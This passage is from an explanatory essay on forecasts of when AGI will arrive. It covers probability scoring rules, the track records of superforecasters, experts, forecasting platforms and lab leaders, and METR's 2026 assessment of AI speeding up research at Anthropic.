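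The interpretation of "by" matters about as much as that of "likely". If the speaker meant before the start of 2028, the date is only one year away, and the 60% reading with b = 2 gives a median of October 2027, ten months earlier than before. The record of each statement should therefore include the exact end date.

Confusing one kind of statement with another causes a much larger error. If the speaker had said that AGI "could come as early as 2028", the early reading of 25% would put the median in June 2030 and the late reading of 10% would put it at the end of 2032, both with b = 2. With the wider spread, the 10% reading puts the median at the end of 2044 and gives only a 33% chance by the end of 2035. Recording "could" as "likely" can therefore shift the median by more than fifteen years, which is a strong reason to check the original wording.

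### Whether to encode such remarks at all

A sceptic can reasonably object that these remarks contain too little information to turn into curves. The speaker supplies one date, and the analyst supplies the probability, the spread and often the definition of AGI. The resulting curve may reflect the analyst's assumptions more than the speaker's views, and its decimal places give a false impression of precision. Some of Kent's colleagues made the same complaint about the odds scale, and one said it gave language "a bogus precision".

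The usual reply is that leaving company leaders out, as Epoch AI did, gives them a weight of zero. That is as much a judgement as a weight of 5% or 10%, and a strong one, since these leaders see unreleased models.

The reply is sound but not decisive, because Metaculus users and survey respondents also read what company leaders say, and their forecasts already reflect some of this information. Adding the leaders as a separate source therefore counts some evidence twice and adds less new information than it seems to.

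The worked examples suggest treating each kind of statement differently. All four curves for "likely by 2028" give at least an 87% chance by 2035, so the speaker's view is clear enough to encode even though the meaning of "likely" is uncertain. The curves for "could come as early as 2028" give between 33% and 87%, depending on which of the readings and spreads above is used. For such remarks it is more honest to follow Kent's rule and print the words beside the combined forecast without turning them into a curve. A target such as OpenAI's falls in between and is worth encoding only for its own milestone, with both readings shown.

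The best solution is to ask the speaker for a number. Wintle and colleagues found that printing the intended range in brackets after each phrase raised the overlap between readers' ranges and the official ones from 32% to 66%, while a link to a table of meanings raised it only to 39%. They also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its verbal forecasts from 2004 to 2011, whose staff resisted at first but got used to them. So it seems workable for an interviewer to ask a company head what percentage they mean by "likely".

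## Checking each source against questions that have resolved

A forecaster can give a clear, consistent probability curve and still be wrong. None of the AGI questions described so far has resolved, so the only way to check a group's accuracy is to score its forecasts on shorter-term questions that have, such as how well AI would do on an exam by a given year. Researchers have done this for superforecasters, for several kinds of expert and, more loosely, for company leaders. The results depend on which questions have resolved and on how the grader treats a near miss.

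### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.69.

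Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest when q equals p. Scoring by the absolute distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% would expect a distance of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, and would do best by reporting 100%.

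The two scores differ most on events a forecaster thought very unlikely. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Much of the disagreement about AGI before 2030 is between small probabilities like these, so the log score separates the forecasters better. But a single 0% forecast for an event that happens makes the log score infinite.

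### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and many nearer-term developments. They worked through four stages, partly in teams, and explained their forecasts in writing. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. For questions that won't resolve for decades, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

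The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses these numbers, but the expert counts by field in the tournament's full report add up to 80: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that occurred. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension. The last two rows of the table apply the scoring rules to those percentages, treating each result as a yes-or-no event.

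| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average probability** | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| **Average Brier score** | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| **Average log score** | 1.55 | 2.60 |

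The experts did clearly better, although both groups did worse than someone who had answered 50% every time. The four results are also less evidence than their number suggests. All four came out on the side of fast progress, so the test favours anyone who expects fast progress, for whatever reason. The same improvements in language models probably caused most of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

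Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The climate questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared in the total. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

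In both fields, the specialists expected more from technology than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. We can't tell from the tournament whether the AI specialists did better because they understood AI or because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the recent trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both algorithms. The no-change algorithm would never forecast AGI, so its good score reflects the choice of questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it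 didn't beat the trend algorithm.

Other comparisons of superforecasters and experts are scarce. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviews the studies its authors could find and reports that the best one found similar accuracy among forecasters and health professionals. It also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure came from a comparison involving the best of several methods for combining forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much better one superforecaster is than one analyst.

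### What the tournament forecast for AGI

In the two XPT questions closest to AGI, forecasters estimated when a single system would count as "advanced AI" and how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| Group | "Advanced AI": median date (90% interval) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
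| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the Bostrom question, so one or two people could have changed either median a lot. About 30 superforecasters answered each question.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, despite months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments. On the date of advanced AI, the spread of the superforecasters' medians shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%.

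The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, which gives little reason to put more weight on the more accurate participants' long-run forecasts. However, the comparison covers risk estimates rather than AGI dates, and its accuracy score is averaged over bioweapons, energy and other subjects as well as AI. Someone who was accurate on AI in particular might still be a better guide to AGI.

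The first AGI-related result from XPT comes in 2030, when the institute can check whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the superforecasters' 1% will get a log score of 4.6 and the AI experts' 9% will get 2.4 (lower is better). If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09. A "no" would therefore be very weak evidence of which group had the better view of AGI.

### A one-year survey of people who follow AI closely

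The institute scored the XPT forecasts when they were nearly three years old. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, tested a different crowd over one year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that 421 people remained after filtering. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

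Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close on the benchmarks and far off on revenue.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
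| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

Part of the revenue error came from the question's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the year-end total of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have doubled or tripled the starting figure. Tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

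The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Respondents were good at extending benchmark trends but did no better than chance at forecasting how a company would judge the dangers, though three questions are too few to support a broader conclusion.

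OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%, which gave late respondents a large advantage. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* therefore ranks those who answered before the announcement separately. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but eighth of the 138 early respondents. Any comparison of forecasters needs to account for when they answered, because a difference of a few weeks can matter more than skill.

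People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI Futures Project says a naive reader might conclude that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, since the median respondent expected that date and forecast the benchmarks about right.

That inference has two problems. First, Epoch AI points out that people can expect HLMI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect low scores, and accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle whether they're right. Second, few respondents gave very late dates, since 90% expected HLMI by 2040. The survey mostly compared people who expected HLMI within five years with people who expected it within 15, and hardly any respondents shared the median ESPAI date of 2047.

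### The panel's forecasts for 2026

LEAP asks its panelists about many of the same benchmarks. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored both its forecasts and his own in October 2026.

Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. About eight months before Todd joined the panel, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. If the two exercises counted scores in the same way, a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts did better with older information than a panel chosen for expertise and accuracy.

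Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, are harder to check because sources give different scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

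A reader's comment under the institute's post helps to reconcile the two figures. The hard set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. A score of 53% would mean eight, perhaps by another model or on another batch, since the benchmark's problems change over time. The 33% is safer to quote because the institute names both the model and the batch. On either figure, AI had already matched the experts' forecast for 2030. But the 14% they expected for 2026 is about two problems, so the forecast missed by three to six problems, too few to measure the error precisely.

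In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long the software tasks that AI models could complete with 80% success would be by the end of the year, as measured by METR. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied a doubling roughly every seven months, and this one model accounted for almost all of the growth they expected by December. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which seemed on track in October.

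Revenue also exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd still rates the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

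Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The panel expected AI to assist with 4% of working tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so steady progress can look slow at first.

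Scoring the forecasts this early overstates how often they underestimated AI progress. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes the forecast level, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. Todd's one forecast that may prove too optimistic, $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, was still unresolved when he published. This bias doesn't explain the misses on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, but an early tally of LEAP's questions will show a higher share of underestimates than a complete one.

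### A famous mathematics problem

In December 2024, ESPAI's median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result by late October. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after the forecast, compared with the roughly 30 years the median implied.

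The milestone may have arrived even sooner, depending on how famous a problem has to be. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture by July 2026. By then, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had also listed the unit distance problem, a question in geometry, among AI's significant autonomous contributions to research.

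A median of 2054 allows for an early result, so an earlier date alone doesn't refute the forecast. If a researcher thought the chance was the same every year, a 30-year median would imply about a 4% chance within 21 months. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, but when one does, it is strong evidence against the forecast if other people had given it a much higher chance.

| Source | Forecast | What has to happen |
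|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | AI solves one or substantially assists |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | 26.5% before 2030; median December 2035 | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof |
| Manifold, July 2025 | 55% for 2025–2029 | Mathematicians formally accept an AI's proof |
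| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | AI solves one |

The Metaculus figures come from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the Manifold price from *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, and LEAP's figure from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Both platform crowds put much more weight on the 2020s than a median of 2054 suggests, but both were small and the two questions have different rules. The Metaculus question can't resolve until a journal has published the proof, and Todd thinks formal validation could take several years. A correct forecast that AI would solve the problem in 2026 could therefore still lose points on Metaculus.

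In November 2025, a larger Metaculus crowd of 230 people gave a 38% chance of "yes" on a different question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The question is about whether AI or human mathematicians will solve the next problem, not when, so the 38% can't serve as a forecast of the date.

Todd blames his own 7% on not expecting FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and on thinking there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Few people predicted the progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

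The researchers' record looked much better a few years ago. Asterisk checked the 32 milestones in ESPAI's 2016 survey against events in 2023 and judged the forecasts about "just right" overall. The miss on mathematics shows that accuracy on a range of tasks up to 2023 did not guarantee accuracy on a harder task after 2024, but it doesn't prove that surveys of AI researchers always predict progress too late.

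Tests of forecasting platforms on AI questions are hard to find, and these few mathematics questions are no substitute for one. On general subjects, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used Brier scores to compare language models with people on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models scored significantly worse than a group of top forecasters but better than the Metaculus crowd, though Lu treats the latter result with caution. This suggests that a few selected people can beat the ordinary crowd, but it doesn't show whether they can do so on questions about AI, where XPT's selected forecasters gave too little probability to what happened.

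### Company leaders under two grading rules

Todd found that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. That looks more favorable to them than the success rate on AI Forecast Ledger, which is one in five. The one success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is a researcher known for warning about AI, not a company leader. He bet that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The misses include Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

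The two results differ largely because the claims are graded differently. The ledger's editors check whether a claim had come true by its deadline, while Todd looks at how late it was. Suppose a leader makes five claims, each for six months ahead, and they come true after 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. The editors would accurately report one hit in five, or 20%, and Todd would accurately report that the claims typically took twice as long as predicted, with all of them inside his range.

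The deadline rule is the better test of whether to rely on a stated date, but the delay is more useful for estimating when something will happen, because a claim that comes true six months late is still quite informative. A claim that never comes true has no delay, however, so averaging only the claims that did come true makes leaders look more accurate than they are. Musk's claim therefore has to count as late by at least the time since the end of 2025.

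Graders also choose what to measure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't test his technical prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists by 2021. As with HLMI and FAOL, AI can gain a capability without the jobs disappearing.

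The 90% claim is similarly hard to grade because the result depends on whose code the grader counts. A discussion in *2025 in AI predictions*, another review of forecasts that fell due that year, concludes that Amodei was probably wrong but that the true share might still be quite high. A pass-or-fail grade would be the same if the share had been far below 90%.

A Brier score would give credit for hedging, but it needs a probability, and leaders rarely supply one. The result therefore depends on what probability the analyst reads into their words. If the speakers behind the ledger's five settled claims had each meant 90%, one hit in five would give an average Brier score of 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If they had each meant 25%, the same record would score 0.16, which is better than 0.25. Whether these people forecast badly or spoke loosely depends on words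 such as "will" and "could", so the grader should record the wording before looking at the outcome.

The next large claim to come due is Anthropic's forecast, published on its website, of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research calls Anthropic the only AI company with official AGI timelines. Under the deadline rule, graders could judge the forecast within months, provided they first agree on how to test whether a system matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Under Todd's rule, a forecast made about two years ahead could take up to six years to come true and still fit the pattern, so this one could not clearly fail until early 2031. Todd's range comes from claims about the next six months, and nobody has yet checked whether the delay grows in proportion for two-year forecasts.

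## Why surveys give the latest dates and lab leaders the earliest

Company leaders expect AGI within a few years, Metaculus users expect it in the early 2030s, and surveyed researchers expect it nearer the middle of the century. These dates could suggest that forecasts get later from insiders to outsiders, with superforecasters somewhere in the middle. The table groups median dates by when forecasters gave them, so that readers can check this pattern. The leaders' entry is a range because they rarely give medians, and the LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

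| When | Researchers and experts | Superforecasters | Metaculus, main AGI question | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | 2061 (ESPAI, 2016) | – | about 2070 (2020) | – |
| 2022 | 2060 (ESPAI), 2046 (XPT) | 2060 (XPT) | 2040 | – |
| 2023 to early 2025 | 2047 (ESPAI, 2023) | – | about 2031 (early 2025) | 2027 to 2030 |
| 2026 | 2050 (LEAP) | 2047 (LEAP) | 2033 (February), 2030 (November) | – |

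Since 2022 the Metaculus crowd has given earlier dates than researchers and experts, and in early 2025 company leaders gave earlier dates than Metaculus. Superforecasters have no consistent place in this order. Their dates were 14 years later than the experts' in the XPT and three years earlier in LEAP. The AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI models, now gives dates as early as any company's, so early dates don't come only from insiders.

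The ordering is also recent. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus median was still 50 years away in 2020. That was later than the date researchers had given in 2016. By late 2022 the Metaculus median had moved about 30 years earlier, while ESPAI's median for HLMI had moved by one year since 2016. A good explanation of the ordering has to cover that change as well as today's gaps.

### Different milestones

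If the groups' dates fall in this order because they were asked about different milestones, people who answer the same question should give about the same date. LEAP's experts and superforecasters nearly did, but the XPT's did not. The XPT superforecasters also gave a date 20 years later than Metaculus users did, even though the XPT question left out the robot test.

One of the widest gaps is between two forecasts of nearly the same milestone. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. In November 2026 every forecaster on the AI Futures team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The three years between the forecasts explain some of the gap. The difference in definitions explains none of it, because a superhuman researcher is harder to achieve and should therefore come later.

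RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes that definitions account for some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still hold very different views.

The way a question is asked also affects the answers, even when the milestone stays the same. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, in the survey that followed the XPT, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts the shares were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't account for such a difference. When a company head says that AGI is coming soon, that is closer to agreeing with a statement than to giving a probability, so part of the gap between leaders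 and surveys may come from the format. Nobody has tested this by asking the leaders both kinds of question.

### Older surveys

Some comparisons set ESPAI's 2023 answers beside this month's Metaculus figure. Researchers would probably give an earlier date if AI Impacts asked them now, since their median HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between the last two rounds with a figure in the table.

The age of the forecasts can't be the main cause, though, because the gap remains between forecasts made at about the same time. In 2022, the ESPAI and Metaculus dates were 20 years apart. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a date 17 years later than the February figure from Metaculus.

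The age of the surveys does help explain why Metaculus came to give earlier dates than the researchers. Its users can revise a forecast any day, while surveys are a year or more apart, so when most news points to faster progress, Metaculus moves to earlier dates before the surveys do. The effect would reverse if most news pointed to slower progress. Between early 2025 and February 2026 the Metaculus median shifted to a date two years later, so a survey from the start of that period would have looked too early by comparison.

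### What insiders can see

If insiders give earlier dates because they have private information, outsiders who learn that information should move their own dates earlier and close much of the gap. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 provides a rare test of this.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

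They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4, and METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

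METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of their evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are less common in ordinary work.

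Readers outside Anthropic can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Insiders therefore have relevant evidence that others lack, but much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to put it together.

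Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version added that a figure above two seemed plausible, a caveat the public version omitted, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. After reading the private version, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

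### How much the METR findings moved forecasters

In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and METR's report was the largest single reason. Before that, the earliest median on the team was Daniel Kokotajlo's, around the end of 2028. The forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues first used METR's findings to estimate the part of the speed-up that AI causes, which they put at 1.7 times the historical pace. This is consistent with 80% of a doubling on a ratio scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

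| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from AI tools | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simplified model of AI improving AI | some time in 2027 |
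| Run the team's own model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on the same sources: METR's estimate, or what Anthropic and its employees report about themselves. The February date also moves later when the team requires its model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2-fold in May 2026.

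Another reason for caution is that, less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. The measurement strongly contradicted the model, but it had a wide margin of error, so either could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly revised the model, though they described their analysis of what went wrong as highly preliminary.

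Others read the same public report differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took it to mean that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also moved to an earlier forecast, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

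Mowshowitz also questions whether the report contained much news, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. If that is right, outsiders had the companies' statements but didn't trust them until someone independent had looked. Insiders still have a kind of information advantage, because they don't have to wonder whether the statements are sincere.

The new evidence moved Kokotajlo's forecast roughly a year earlier, and those of colleagues with later dates by more. This is a large change for a milestone two years away, but small compared with the 17 to 20 years between platforms and expert surveys. It also comes from people who already forecast early dates. LEAP's spring round closed almost six months before METR published, so its medians can't show how far experts in general would move.

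Insiders' impressions are a weaker kind of private information than their data. In a survey on AI use published by METR (2026) in May, participants reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt figures that high. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report also found that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. People who use a tool every day may still misjudge how much it speeds up research.

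### Commercial incentives

Company leaders benefit from early dates, and some of what they publish shows signs of this incentive, such as Anthropic's change from "could emerge" to "we expect". But if salesmanship explained most of the gap, people with no stake in a company should give much later dates on similar evidence, and lab employees speaking anonymously should be less confident than their bosses.

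The available evidence mostly goes against the idea that lab leaders give early dates to promote their products. The AI Futures Project sells no models and campaigns for a slowdown, yet its dates are as early as the companies'. Its record shows that people can be too early without a product to promote. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the project's own scenario. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75%. Company leaders' promises have also tended to come true, though late.

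In an interview study discussed below, anonymous lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while four former lab researchers had mixed views. This difference could arise because a salary makes people more confident or because doubters are more likely to leave, and a sample of four is too small to tell which.

Incentives can also favour caution. A company that has to act when its research speeds up past a threshold has a reason to publish the lower estimate of that speedup, whether or not this influenced Anthropic in August. Academics face pressures too. One researcher in the study recalled that in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. Another said that bringing up an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps building better AI, risks a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". It would therefore be a mistake to treat the researchers' date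 as neutral and correct only the leaders' dates for bias.

### Who joins a lab and who joins a platform

Researchers choose where they work, and that choice may depend on when they expect AGI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that 40% of them take jobs at leading labs, compared with 10% of the other 800. The labs then employ 80 people who expect AGI within ten years and 80 who don't, so half of their staff expect it that soon. Among the 840 researchers outside the labs, only 120 do, or 14%. This gap arises without anyone learning anything new or changing their mind.

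For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Most company researchers saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research. Academics' views varied widely, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good research ideas than carrying them out.

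Participants offered several reasons for the divide. Those at labs mentioned a selection effect, in which "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. One described seeing progress first-hand and watching earlier objections fail. Others talked about culture, saying that lab leaders encourage discussion of AI improving itself, while one professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". Participants also tended to say that their colleagues agreed with them.

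The study doesn't show how much each reason contributes. It doesn't give median dates, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Ten were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the rest through papers or workshops on related subjects, so the academics had probably thought about the question more than their colleagues. The divide in the wider field could therefore be larger. Field and colleagues also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the transcripts into positions, and did not test whether a second human coder would have agreed with the first author's themes.

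Forecasting platforms have self-selected participants too. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. Half of AI Digest's self-selected respondents expected HLMI by 2030, little more than a year after ESPAI's researchers had given a median of 2047. Samotsvety's forecasters, who have engaged far more with AI than the XPT superforecasters, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by a date about 18 years earlier than the superforecasters did. The questions differed, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so interest in AI is only one possible cause of the gap.

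Some XPT teams argued for earlier dates on the grounds that people who have thought longest about AGI tend to expect it sooner. Studying AGI may lead people to the right answer, or people who already expect it soon may be more likely to study it. Following the same people from before they took an interest would help separate these explanations, but none of these groups has such a record.

### Forecasting skill, knowledge of AI and the pace of change

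In the XPT, superforecasters gave later dates than AI specialists, perhaps because good general forecasters often start from how rarely the world changes quickly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows where some of the difference came from. It puts the superforecasters' forecasts into Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model but leaves the model's estimate of the required computation unchanged. The resulting chance that someone could afford to train a transformative system by 2050 was about 20%, compared with about 46% in Cotra's 2020 version.

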